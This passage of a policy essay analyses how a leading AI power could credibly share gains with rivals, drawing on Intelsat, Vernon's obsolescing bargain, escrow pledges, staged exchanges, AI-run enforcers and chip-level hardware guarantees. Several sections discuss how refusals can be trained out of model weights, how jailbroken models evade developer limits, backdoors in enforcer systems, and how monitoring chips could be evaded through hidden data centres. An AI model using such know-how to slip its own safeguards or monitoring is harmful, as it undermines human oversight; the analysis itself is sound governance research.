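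Britain also recovered part of its veto through the American air bases on its soil. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill confirmed that using these bases in an emergency would be a joint decision. The agreement covered only the bases, not the bomb in general, but Britain had leverage over them because the Americans wanted to keep them.

An AI leader could stop sharing research as easily as the United States did, and it might depend on others for chips or chipmaking machines, much as the Americans depended on ore from the Congo. But a trailing party in AI may be worse off than Britain was. Britain was an American ally, and nobody in London expected the United States to use its lead to take over the country. Britain also had years to respond, whereas a trailing party might have only months during an intelligence explosion. Britain tested its first bomb less than six years after deciding to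 build one, and the 1958 agreement came twelve years after the McMahon Act.

### Intelsat's temporary terms

In the Quebec Agreement, the Americans accepted obligations that outlasted their need for Britain. The founders of Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites, instead signed interim terms in August 1964 that openly favoured the United States. They agreed to replace these terms within a few years.

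The United States was the only Western country that could launch such satellites. Its member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Comsat managed the system and received 61 percent of the ownership, against 30.5 percent for Western Europe and 8.5 percent for Canada, Australia and Japan together. New members could take up to 17 percent of the total, which would come from the existing members in proportion to their shares, so Comsat's share could never fall below 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 percent. Votes followed ownership. An important decision needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, so Comsat could block any decision but could not make important ones alone.

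The members were to receive a report on permanent terms by January 1969 and aimed to have the terms in force a year later. The conference opened in February 1969, the members signed the new agreements in August 1971, and the agreements took effect in February 1973, about three years late.

| | Interim terms (1964) | Permanent terms (signed 1971) |
|---|---|---|
| American ownership | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | In proportion to use, with no guaranteed majority |
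| American votes | Same as ownership | Same as ownership, but at most 40% |
| Important decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Management | Comsat | A director general, after a transition during which Comsat kept a contract |

Under the new rules, the United States could still block a decision as long as it held more than a third of the votes, unless all but three governors agreed. As other countries used the satellites more, Comsat's ownership fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s, and from then on it needed allies even to prevent a two-thirds majority.

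The interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to settle. It gave the majority up partly because it wanted one worldwide telephone system, which required other countries' cooperation. A call from New York to Lagos, for example, needs a ground station in Nigeria. The Europeans were already working on their own satellites, and if the other members had built regional systems, Comsat would have owned a larger share of a less valuable network. The United States needed its partners more as the network grew, whereas it stopped needing British scientists once the bomb was built.

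Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as its preferred model. It proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries build AGI together, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, as Comsat could make routine decisions with its 61 percent. The most important decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty's terms are interim, and permanent ones would follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner.

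The comparison with Intelsat may not hold, because its members renegotiated while the American advantage was shrinking. Talks held five years after AGI could come when that advantage is at its greatest, and AI may not need facilities in other countries the way Intelsat needed ground stations like the one in Lagos. If the interim terms continued whenever talks failed, as Intelsat's did, the United States would have little reason to finish the talks. Forethought proposes technical safeguards against American defection, but these would have to work when the United States needs its partners least. Renegotiating before AGI would suit the other members better, though they would be bargaining without knowing what AGI can do.

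### Mines and oil wells

Deals between governments and foreign investors provide far more cases than deals over atomic bombs or satellites. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a mine has to offer a foreign company good terms because the company can take its money elsewhere. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, and the government asks for better terms.

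Suppose a mine costs 100 to open and then earns 20 a year for ten years after running costs. The company wants at least 120 in total, so the government offers a tax of 40 percent, which leaves the company 12 a year. Once the mine is open, the company will keep it running for any positive return, so the government can raise the tax to 90 percent. The company then receives 2 a year, or 20 in total, and loses 80 on the venture. This is the hold-up game with a government as the buyer. Vernon adds that success weakens the company's bargaining position, because the risk that justified generous terms disappears and local people learn how to run the business.

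Saudi Arabia, for example, granted an oil concession to Standard Oil of California in 1933, when nobody knew whether the country had oil worth selling. In 1950 it obtained half the profits of the company's successor, Aramco, whose American owners could credit much of the new payment against their US taxes. Saudi Arabia acquired 25 percent of Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent the next year, and completed its purchase in 1980. The American companies continued to supply staff and buy much of the oil, roles that Saudi Arabia could not easily fill with others.

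Vernon's pattern fits other industries less well. Stephen Kobrin tested it in 1987 on subsidiaries of American manufacturers in developing countries. He found little sign that the subsidiaries' bargaining position weakened with time, particularly where technology kept changing, because the host country still depended on the parent company for the next product.

An AI developer that builds data centres abroad resembles both kinds of company. It cannot move the buildings, so the host can demand a larger share of the computing power. But chips become outdated within a few years, and the host will need new ones as well as the developer's latest models. A government that seized the site might soon be left with outdated machines. In Vernon's bargain, the host gains the upper hand because the investor's costs are sunk, not because the host has better technology, so the party with the upper hand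 may well be behind in AI.

### Who asks for new terms

The best-known figures on infrastructure contracts come from *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004) by J. Luis Guasch of the World Bank. He collected data on more than 1,000 concessions that Latin American and Caribbean governments granted between 1985 and 2000. A concession lets a private company run a service such as a water system or toll road for a fixed period, often 20 or 30 years. Guasch counted only substantial changes to the contract as renegotiations, and left out adjustments that the contract had scheduled.

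| Sector | Concessions renegotiated | Average time before renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 30% | 2.2 years |
| Electricity | 10% | 2.3 years |
| Transport | 55% | 3.1 years |
| Water and sanitation | 74% | 1.6 years |

Companies asked for the changes in 61 percent of cases, governments in 26 percent and both together in 13 percent. Vernon's theory would lead one to expect that governments usually asked, once the companies had sunk their money. The changes also often favored the companies. Prices to users rose in 62 percent of the renegotiations, and the company got more time to make its promised investments in 69 percent.

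A government that has handed over its water system cannot cut off the water while it looks for another operator, and it may have boasted about the deal to voters. A company that knows this can win the contract with an unrealistically low price and then ask for more. Guasch's figures are consistent with this strategy, since the parties renegotiated 46 percent of the concessions awarded by competitive bidding but only 8 percent of those negotiated directly. The difference may also arise because companies that negotiate directly get generous terms from the start and have no need to ask for more.

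Some of these contracts failed for reasons unrelated to bargaining power. Mexico's currency collapsed in 1994 and Brazil's fell sharply in 1999, which hurt companies that had borrowed in dollars and charged their customers in pesos or reais. A sensible government might have agreed to new terms even with a company it could easily replace. But economic shocks cannot explain everything. Renegotiation came after 2.2 years on average, very early in a contract meant to last decades, and companies facing the same crisis did not all ask for changes.

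Regulators seem to have made renegotiation less common. The parties renegotiated 17 percent of the concessions awarded when a regulator was in place, compared with 61 percent of those awarded without one. Countries that set up a regulator first may also have written better contracts, so the gap probably overstates the effect of having a regulator.

A government that relied on a leader's AI to run its hospitals, tax offices and power grid would be in a similar position to a city with a private water company. It could sign a long contract at a low price and find two years later that the leader wanted more. Its bargaining position would be even weaker than the city's if it had closed the offices that used to do the work, because another company can learn to run a water system, but the leader's rivals might have no comparable AI to offer. The contracts in Guasch's data were at least backed by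 courts and, in some countries, by regulators with authority over the company.

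## Handing over assets before the leader is known

The parties to an early sharing deal could each hand over something of value while neither knows who will lead, so that the trailing party does not have to rely entirely on a later payment. Similarly, a city can demand a large deposit before a water company takes over the pipes, to protect itself if the company later comes back for better terms.

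A leader can break a promise of 5,000 units by not handing them over. If China already holds the units, the United States has to seize them to break the deal, which usually involves some loss. If the seizure destroyed 3,000 units, the United States would gain 2,000 by breaking the deal instead of 5,000. A government can also pass off a missed transfer as a delay or a dispute over wording, but everyone recognises a seizure. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* describes positions from which an opponent can dislodge you only by an overt act, and repeats Walter Lippmann's comparison with the plate glass window of a jewellery shop, which a thief can smash easily but not quietly.

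Today each power has only 10 units, so neither can hand over 5,000 in advance. They must instead exchange claims on later wealth, or something a much richer leader would still need or miss.

### Shares in each other's AI

The United States and China could swap shares in the businesses developing their AI. Suppose each holds 20 percent of the other's business, and the American business ends up worth 10,000 units and the Chinese one worth 1. China then has about 2,001 units and the United States about 8,000. If the two businesses are worth the same on the day of the swap, neither side has to pay the other.

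With the logarithmic utility of the running example, even a small swap does a great deal (own arithmetic, rounded):

| Share each side holds in the other's AI | What the trailing party ends up with (units) | Guaranteed sum worth as much to each side beforehand (units) | Leader's gain from confiscating the stake (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1% | 101 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 501 | 2,180 | 500 |
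| 20% | 2,001 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A swap of 1 percent makes the future ten times as valuable to each side as racing without a swap, because it rescues the loser from near-ruin. It also leaves the leader less reason to break the deal, since confiscating a 1 percent stake makes it only 1 percent richer, while confiscating a half share doubles its wealth. Rivals who doubt that anyone could enforce the deal might therefore do better with a small stake than with an even split. This assumes they fear ruin as much as logarithmic utility implies.

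The leader can make a rival's stake nearly worthless without openly confiscating it. If China owns 20 of an American company's 100 shares and the company issues 300 new ones to its own government for a token price, China's holding falls to 5 percent. The company could also build its next model in a new firm that China has no share in. Company law usually limits such moves, but courts have to enforce it, and the share register, the directors and the data centres are all in the leader's country. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI survived while the two companies rewrote most of their other terms, but both companies answer to American courts. Cross-held shares therefore work better between rival companies in one country than between rival governments, and they fail even there once the leader can ignore the courts.

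China could spend cash paid in advance on hospitals and power stations before anyone leads, and a leader would find those harder to recover than a bank balance. But a favourite can pay only out of its present wealth, and the recipient might spend the money on its own AI programme and overtake the favourite.

The most detailed proposal for sharing AI equity between states is part of Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-style AGI project. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other founding members would share 15 percent. Investors would buy 23 percent in stages to pay for successive training runs. The last 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. Good standing mainly requires not training frontier models without the project's permission. The plan gives these countries equity so that they benefit from the project and have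 less reason to steal models or cut corners on safety to keep up. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.026 percent from the equal portion.

This last allocation is closer to a promise than to a transfer, because the members decide which countries are in good standing and can later decide that a country no longer is. That decision needs a two-thirds majority, which protects outsiders from the United States acting alone but not from the founders acting together.

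Governments may resist transfers they cannot take back. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on AI governance, separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Money normally counts as benefit-sharing, but the post notes that very lucrative, irrevocable payments start to look like power-sharing. It also argues that benefits alone probably would not persuade China to stop developing the most advanced AI, because the United States could defect later and leave China with little. An American government would therefore find it hardest to approve the irrevocable transfers that would reassure China.

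### Inputs that the leader keeps needing

A trailing party can also keep some control over something the leader's AI needs to run. Forethought's proposed project would put half of its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work, and give each founder one part of them. Forethought proposes both measures to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project has built AGI.

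Unlocking the weights takes two-thirds of the plan's nine founders, or six, so the United States could not do it alone and any four members could block it. But the project has to unlock the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines at that moment may be able to copy the weights. Shutdown switches on American soil have a similar weakness, since American engineers could disconnect them. The switches also add a risk of shutdown. If each of the nine governments had a 1 percent chance per year of using its switch in error or as blackmail, that risk would be about 9 percent a year.

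New chips may give the partners more leverage, because the leader has to keep buying them. Forethought chose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders for their place in the supply chain. They could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or to supply China instead. Britain was in a similar position when the American bomb programme needed uranium ore from the Congo.

How long such a hold lasts depends on how quickly the leader can replace the input. Suppose the deal obliges the leader to pay 500 units a year indefinitely, and a unit next year is worth 0.9 units now. The payments are then worth 5,000 units today. If the leader stops paying, its partners stop supplying chips, and it loses 1,000 units of output a year until it can make its own. If that would take seven years, the lost output is worth about 5,220 units, more than the payments, so the leader keeps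 the deal. If it would take six, the lost output is worth about 4,690 units, and the leader breaks the deal.

The leader can also start building the replacement while it is still paying. If its own chip industry takes ten years to build and it begins on the day of signing, the partners lose their leverage after four years, when six years of building remain. A stockpile of chips shortens the wait further. So does advanced AI, if it can design chips and run factories better than people can. The leader's dependence may therefore end soonest when the trailing party needs protection most. Partners who rely on joint control need to watch for new factories as closely as for missed payments.

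Other kinds of sharing give the trailing party no leverage over the leader. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer monitored access to models on its own servers, models one to three generations old, or chips that can run existing models but not train new ones. These restrictions are meant to spread benefits without giving up the American lead or spreading dangerous capabilities, but each one also makes the offer weaker insurance for the trailing party. A leader can cut off server access within hours, and although it cannot recall a copy of the weights, that copy loses value as the leader's newer systems improve.

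### Exchange in small steps

Two parties who do not trust each other can exchange assets bit by bit. Suppose the United States and China agree to exchange assets that cost each giver 1,000 units and are worth 1,500 to each recipient, so both would gain 500. If the United States goes first and hands over everything at once, China can keep it and send nothing, saving 1,000 units.

If a total of 1,000 is split into ten equal rounds, China can save at most 100 by one breach. With 100 rounds it can save at most 10, and with *n* rounds at most 1,000/*n*. After a breach, China also loses the gains from every later round. If it cheats in round four of ten, it saves 100 but gives up 300, the gain of 50 from each of the six remaining rounds.

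But both sides know that round ten is the last. Once the United States has made its tenth transfer, China gains nothing further by reciprocating, so it would keep the 100. The United States foresees this and withholds the tenth transfer. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, as it does when both sides know when cooperation will end, so no asset ever changes hands. Cutting the transfer into a million pieces would limit what a trusting party could lose, but two calculating parties would still exchange nothing.

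The limit of 1,000/*n* also includes only the value of the asset itself. If one more batch of computing power could decide who wins the race, a breach in that round might be worth far more than the batch.

*A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) shows how small steps can work when nobody knows which will be the last. A seller invests in instalments, and after each one the buyer decides whether to reimburse the seller. The buyer keeps the benefit either way, and no contract is possible, so if the seller invested everything at once, the buyer would pay nothing. With instalments, the buyer pays because the seller would otherwise stop investing.

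In each round, a buyer that doesn't pay keeps the instalment it has just received but loses everything still to come. The buyer has less to lose as the investment nears completion, so the instalments have to shrink. In Pitchford and Snyder's example, each instalment has a 10 percent chance of being the last because the relationship may break down for outside reasons. If the ideal total is scaled to 1,000 units, the first five instalments are about 203, 114, 75, 54 and 41. The first secures 70 percent of the possible gain, and the first five together secure 91 percent. The total approaches 810 units, short of the ideal 1,000. As the chance of a breakdown falls towards zero, the result approaches the ideal.

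The exchange between the United States and China can follow the same pattern. If breakdowns are too rare to matter and each round is two-thirds the size of the one before, the gains still to come always just outweigh the gain from cheating. The rounds are then about 333 units, 222, 148 and so on without end. After ten rounds, the two sides have exchanged 983 of the 1,000 units.

Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, object that such a schedule is impractical because it requires infinitely many steps and never delivers the whole good. They assume instead that at least one party ignores very small gains, perhaps because it dislikes breaking its word or looking greedy. In their example, a ferryman takes a passenger across a river. The passenger pays on arrival, before leaving the boat, and the ferryman then opens the door, which takes him almost no effort.

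Suppose China would not bother to cheat for 5 units or less. It will then make a final transfer of 5, which is worth 7.5 to the United States. The United States will therefore hand over 7.5 before it, which is worth 11.25 to China, and so on back to the first transfer. Each transfer can be 1.5 times as large as the one after it, and seven transfers from each side complete the exchange. The assumption that neither side would cheat for a small gain is plausible for a passenger and a ferryman, but less so for governments that rely on AI agents to negotiate. The agents in the hold-up experiment offered 1 for a unit worth 22. A rival may also care about the last step even if it takes no effort. Sending the password to an encrypted model is easy, but it might let the other side win the race.

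Building something together is harder than exchanging things. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns paying towards a project until they finish it. Neither can recover what it has paid, and some projects that would benefit both never get finished. The outcome is efficient in a subscription game, where the partners pledge money and pay only once the pledges cover the full cost. States could finance a shared data centre this way to avoid paying for one that is never finished, though they would still need someone to collect the pledges.

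A leader may emerge before any of these schedules is complete. If inspectors need two weeks between transfers, fourteen transfers take six months. Large early rounds limit the damage, since an exchange with shrinking rounds that stops after three has still moved 704 units each way. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small steps that the parties can reverse, such as China halting its programme without dismantling it, which protects China if the United States defects. But a leader that could reverse its own steps could take back what it had handed over, so reversible steps help only when the party that ends up behind takes them.

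### Pledges that the leader would lose

Rulers in antiquity guaranteed treaties by handing over prominent people as hostages, who came home when their side had kept its word. The economist Oliver Williamson applied this idea to trade in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He distinguishes threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage, from commitments, which both sides make to safeguard a relationship. Each party to an early sharing deal could likewise deposit something valuable, which it would lose if it took the lead and then broke the deal.

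*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It argues that just spending money to show good faith would fail. Suppose the United States burned 6,000 units. Once it led, it would still get 5,000 units from keeping the deal and 10,000 from breaking it, so it would still break it. A country that planned a betrayal would also pay at least as willingly as an honest one, since it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack.

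Patell and Guest prefer what they call reducible costs, which a country pays at the start and recovers by behaving well. If the United States deposits 6,000 units, it ends up with 11,000 by keeping the deal and 10,000 by breaking it. The deposit has to exceed the 5,000 units that the leader gains from a breach, and it has to be larger still if the leader might take it back by force. In the running example, a leader with an even chance of taking it back would keep its word only if the deposit exceeded about 8,660 units.

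No power with 10 units can deposit 5,000. If each deposited half of what it owns now, the deposit could secure a payment of no more than 5 units. The trailing party would end up with 6 units instead of 1, which is worth having but far from an even split. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest recognise this as one of the main difficulties with escrow, in which a third party holds the deposit.

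One proposal is to have the deposit grow with the American economy. But then the United States has to add to it every year, and a leader that no longer needs the deal can stop, so the future additions are only a promise. Another proposal is to deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. These would keep their value, but it is hard to imagine a government giving up 5,000 units to recover the original Declaration of Independence.

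Chips are a better candidate because a country can use them while they serve as a pledge. The United States could house many of its chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The pledge could also last indefinitely. If a deposit were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait for that date and then attack. If wealth were proportional to computing power, a leader would have to keep more than half of its chips abroad, since losing half of 10,000 units would exactly cancel the 5,000 it gained. But chips become outdated within a few years, so the pledge loses value unless the leader keeps sending new ones.

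It is not obvious who should hold the pledge. A neutral country might give in to pressure, or accept 1,000 units from a leader that wants its deposit back. The trailing party has more reason to refuse, but if it can use the asset, it may falsely claim a breach and seize it. Pledging an asset that is valuable to the leader but useless to the holder removes that temptation.

A pledge that is useless to its holder is again open to renegotiation. Suppose China holds a pledge that is worth 6,000 to the United States and nothing to China. The United States breaks the deal and gains 5,000. China could now destroy the pledge, but both sides would do better if the United States bought it back. If they split the difference, the United States pays 3,000 and comes out 2,000 ahead. To deter a United States that expects this bargain, the pledge has to be worth more than 10,000 to it. A holder that destroys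 the pledge as soon as it detects a breach leaves no time to bargain. Patell and Guest propose rapid destruction for a related reason. The United States would then have to strike its rival and the pledge at the same moment.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* also lists escrow among the ways to make a promise credible, but warns that such tools may stop working once a leader would lose almost nothing by defecting. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such arrangements today, and they are not sure that it should.

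Handing over assets early is more promising if rivals doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, or that the United States would gain and abuse one. In the earlier example of preventive war, the trailing party would lose 2 units by fighting, and it attacks if it sees more than a 44 percent chance that the leader will take everything. If it puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 60 percent and is certain that the leader would abuse it, it attacks. If a deposit convinced it that there was a 30 percent chance of restraint, the chance of losing everything would fall to 42 percent, and it would not attack. A deposit far too small to guarantee an even split could therefore still prevent a war.

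## Binding the leader with enforcers, machines and review dates

A deposit gives the leader something to lose if it breaks its word. A country can also stake its reputation on a promise, or arrange beforehand to be unable to break it. Patell and Guest consider these options for an American promise not to "trample" rivals, meaning to destroy them with the help of powerful AI. This is a more modest promise than giving rivals half of 10,000 units, but a leader that is free to overrun its rivals is also free to stop paying them, so both promises face the same obstacles.

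### Penalties that shrink and intentions that change

A penalty that hurts a country today may matter little to it once it dominates the others. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose other countries could impose sanctions that take 3 of the United States' present 10 units. That is a serious threat now, but it would hardly matter to a leader that gains 5,000 units by breaking the even split. Even sanctions that took 30 percent of the leader's 10,000 units would leave it with 7,000, compared with 5,000 if it kept its word.

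Intentions can change too, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New people take office, and those already there may want more as dominance comes within reach. Standard models of signalling leave this out. They assume that a government's aims stay fixed, so a rival that learns them today also knows what they will be later. Let *p* be the chance that a well-meaning government turns aggressive before it leads. A rival that believes the government's present assurances still prefers a preventive war if *p* is greater than the loss from that war divided by the loss from being trampled. If those losses are 2 and 5 units, the limit is 40 percent. If each of five changes of government has a 10 percent chance of bringing aggressive leaders to power, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent, just over the limit.

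A promise therefore has to bind even a government that wants to break it. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's list of four kinds of sacrifice a country can make to be believed.

| Kind of cost | When the country pays | Does keeping its word reduce the bill? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public anger over a broken pledge |
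| Sunk cost | At once | No | Money spent to show good faith |
| Instalment cost | Later, often every year | No | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, it gets the money back | A deposit in escrow |

Instalment costs fail for the same reason as burning money at the start. The leader bears them whether or not it keeps its word, so an aggressive government would accept them as readily as an honest one. Raising them enough to deter the aggressive government would deter the honest one too.

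Tying hands avoids this difficulty in principle, but the penalty for breaking the pledge has to exceed what an aggressive government would gain. Foreign governments have little hold over a dominant power, and American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profits. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might rather be an admired power that had outgrown its rivals than a hated one that had crushed them, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

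Domestic law could make it harder for the leader to break a deal. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, or abolish the status that lets the Pentagon describe its most secret programmes to only a handful of lawmakers. The next government would inherit these rules, which offers a little protection if intentions change. But the wording matters. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules about weapons designed by AI could also alarm rivals, who might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

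### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest's more radical idea is the foreclosure guarantee, a step the United States takes now that makes it very hard or impossible to trample anyone later. A rival sure of the guarantee would not have to guess American intentions or work out whether a penalty was large enough. The guarantee could limit what AI systems are able to do, so that none could, for example, design a weapon that disables another country's nuclear forces. Or it could make them refuse such requests, even from their own operators.

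Rivals would have to verify that the American systems they know about have the promised limits and that no other powerful systems exist. Proving the absence of other systems is much harder and might require tracking most of the computing power in the country. The United States would also want to keep its methods secret from the inspectors.

Even a perfect guarantee about AI systems might leave gaps. An AI that helps with ordinary science may produce a discovery that people can turn into a weapon without its further help. Preventing this would require limits on a great deal of useful research. AI systems also help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee to the next and refuse to work on any successor that lacked it. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Such a guarantee would also make it harder for developers to correct an AI whose goals turn out to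 be wrong. And a method that could make respect for sovereignty permanent could also make badly chosen or malicious principles permanent.

Foreclosure has another limit in an early sharing deal, because a leader breaks the even split just by failing to hand over 5,000 units. An AI that refuses to attack China does not make the leader pay. Its refusal protects what the trailing party already holds, so it is more useful when combined with shares, data centres or chips that changed hands before anyone took the lead.

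### An enforcer built by both sides

Moorhouse suggests in the Forethought essay that the United States and China could jointly create an impartial military force, run by AI systems bound to enforce their deal. The less the leader fears ruin, the stronger the force must be. With the logarithmic utility of the running example, a leader keeps the even split if breaking it carries more than about a 7.5 percent chance of falling to 1 unit. For a risk-neutral leader, the threshold is about 50 percent.

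World police forces have not been feasible because, as Moorhouse puts it, capturing a powerful enough enforcer "becomes the highest-stakes game in town". He thinks AI might change this. If both countries design the motives of the systems in control, those motives could in principle be easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. Present technology offers little support for this hope. Patell and Guest say that getting AI systems to reliably refuse certain requests is an unsolved problem, and users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Each country would also worry that the other had built in a hidden backdoor.

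The enforcer would also have to keep pace with the leader. If the leader's AI improves tenfold in a year, a force built on last year's systems may be powerless against it. Only the leader could then supply better systems, so it would be equipping the force meant to constrain it.

The two countries also have to decide whether they can change the terms. If the enforcer accepts any change they both sign, it acts like a court that prevents breach but permits renegotiation, and the leader can still buy out a ceiling on dangerous systems. If it accepts no changes, any mistake the countries made because they didn't understand the technology becomes permanent.

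The countries might instead merge some of their functions, so that neither could easily manage alone. Moorhouse compares this with the early European Union, whose members pooled trade policy and later currency, partly to make war less thinkable. He also cites Goldstein and Salib's (2025) proposal that the major powers develop frontier AI together. Unlike an Intelsat-style project among allies, this would be a joint project between rivals.

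Any of these arrangements has to be ready before one side gains the advantage it is meant to restrain. *freeing thucydides*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI could end the old pattern of war between rising and established powers. A reader replied that a faster-changing world usually makes commitment problems worse, and that the post needed to show AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the danger of one side taking everything. Moorhouse adds that governments may find the most promising mechanisms too strange to trust.

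### AI systems that retaliate and AI systems that refuse

A trailing party's threat to retaliate is weak if both sides would prefer to cancel the punishment once the deal is broken. Moorhouse would leave the punishment to AI systems programmed to carry it out. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" was a crude version, designed to launch nuclear missiles if an attack had wiped out the leadership. AI systems could answer a small breach with a small punishment, which makes the threat easier to believe and a mistake less catastrophic. A country could also bind itself by letting AI systems damage its own economy or weapons if it broke the deal.

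Patell and Guest call this last arrangement automatic degradation. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could complain to the United Nations Security Council of a serious violation, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but not the return of sanctions. Unlike a power switch, however, the sanctions depended on governments recognising them: when Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

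The switch would depend on good evidence. A rival could forge signs of an attack to cripple the United States, and an accidental fault could do the same damage. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent per year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is about 40 percent. An override would deal with false alarms, but a leader determined to break the deal would use it too. The larger the punishment, the more certainty a country will demand before it installs the switch, so the punishments big enough to deter a leader are the hardest to agree on.

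Each side also has to check that the other's device is real. Moorhouse notes that China would still face an observation problem, because instead of watching for an American breach it would have to confirm that an American system would detect one and act on it. The United States could also build new data centres that the switch did not reach. Patell and Guest suggest having such construction trigger the punishment, which works only if someone discovers it.

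AI systems could also refuse to take part in a breach. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and train models to follow them. The United States could require these documents to include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which it has already promised in the United Nations Charter. Officials might be able to evade the rule, but removing it would take a deliberate step that others might notice, particularly if the law required a public process for changing the document.

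China would need much more before it could treat refusal as a guarantee, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals out of it. It would need proof that the model had the rule when it was built, that nobody had altered it since, and that the armed forces were not using a different model.

Weapons could have similar limits. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Locks on nuclear weapons already stop individual officers from launching them without authority, but they do not stop the government that holds the codes. An active shield has to recognise an attack correctly even when its owner is faking one to make it fire first and the enemy is trying to stop it from firing. Each side would therefore argue for a definition of attack that it secretly knew how to fake. A missile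 that disables itself on crossing a set border is easier to agree on, because it only has to detect its own location. Either kind of restricted weapon must make up most of the arsenal, or the leader will use the others.

### Limits built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would build the limits into AI chips. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant casing with a second processor that monitors its work. In a verification-based agreement, this processor only produces trustworthy reports, for example that a data centre has trained no model above a certain size. Countries punish violations by other means, including by leaving the agreement themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processor blocks forbidden computations and accepts new rules only if all the governments in charge have signed them.

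Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that such chips could support. One keeps the balance of power roughly as it is, for instance by capping computing power or requiring the leader to share its models. The other lets the leader pull ahead but stops it from threatening anyone's sovereignty. Leaders would much prefer the second promise. A trailing party has reason to hold out for the first, because unforeseen threatening technologies may appear only when it is too weak to demand new limits. An early sharing deal lies between the two, since it lets one power lead in technology but requires it to share some of the proceeds.

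Governments would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each build a monitoring processor for every device, with the chip locking itself if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also need to test finished chips. If they took apart one in a thousand at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. They would also need to track ordinary chips without the processor and any restricted chips that a government claimed to have lost. An attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model from inside the system. Patell and Guest report that the technology's developers think it might still take several years.

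Control over the rules also creates bargaining problems. Developers will find bugs and AI will change, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules expire after, say, three months, when chips without an update would lock down. If every government has to sign the update, any of them can threaten to shut down everyone's AI. A leader that had secretly freed its own chips could shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, a majority could be allowed to extend the old rules. But then a group of governments might publicly agree to stricter rules, quietly sign an extension of the looser ones, and keep using the looser ones in hidden data centres.

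### How much the first defector gains

To compare these designs, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two powers that both keep an agreement until one defects and restarts the race. They count the agreement as worth 1 to each power. Winning the race is worth *V*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI, is worth 0. If *d* is the risk of catastrophe in an unrestrained race and *w* the first defector's chance of winning when there is none, neither power defects as long as

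*V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

| Value of winning (*V*) | Risk of catastrophe (*d*) | Defecting pays if the first defector's chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 and 10 percent reasonable. They base the risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

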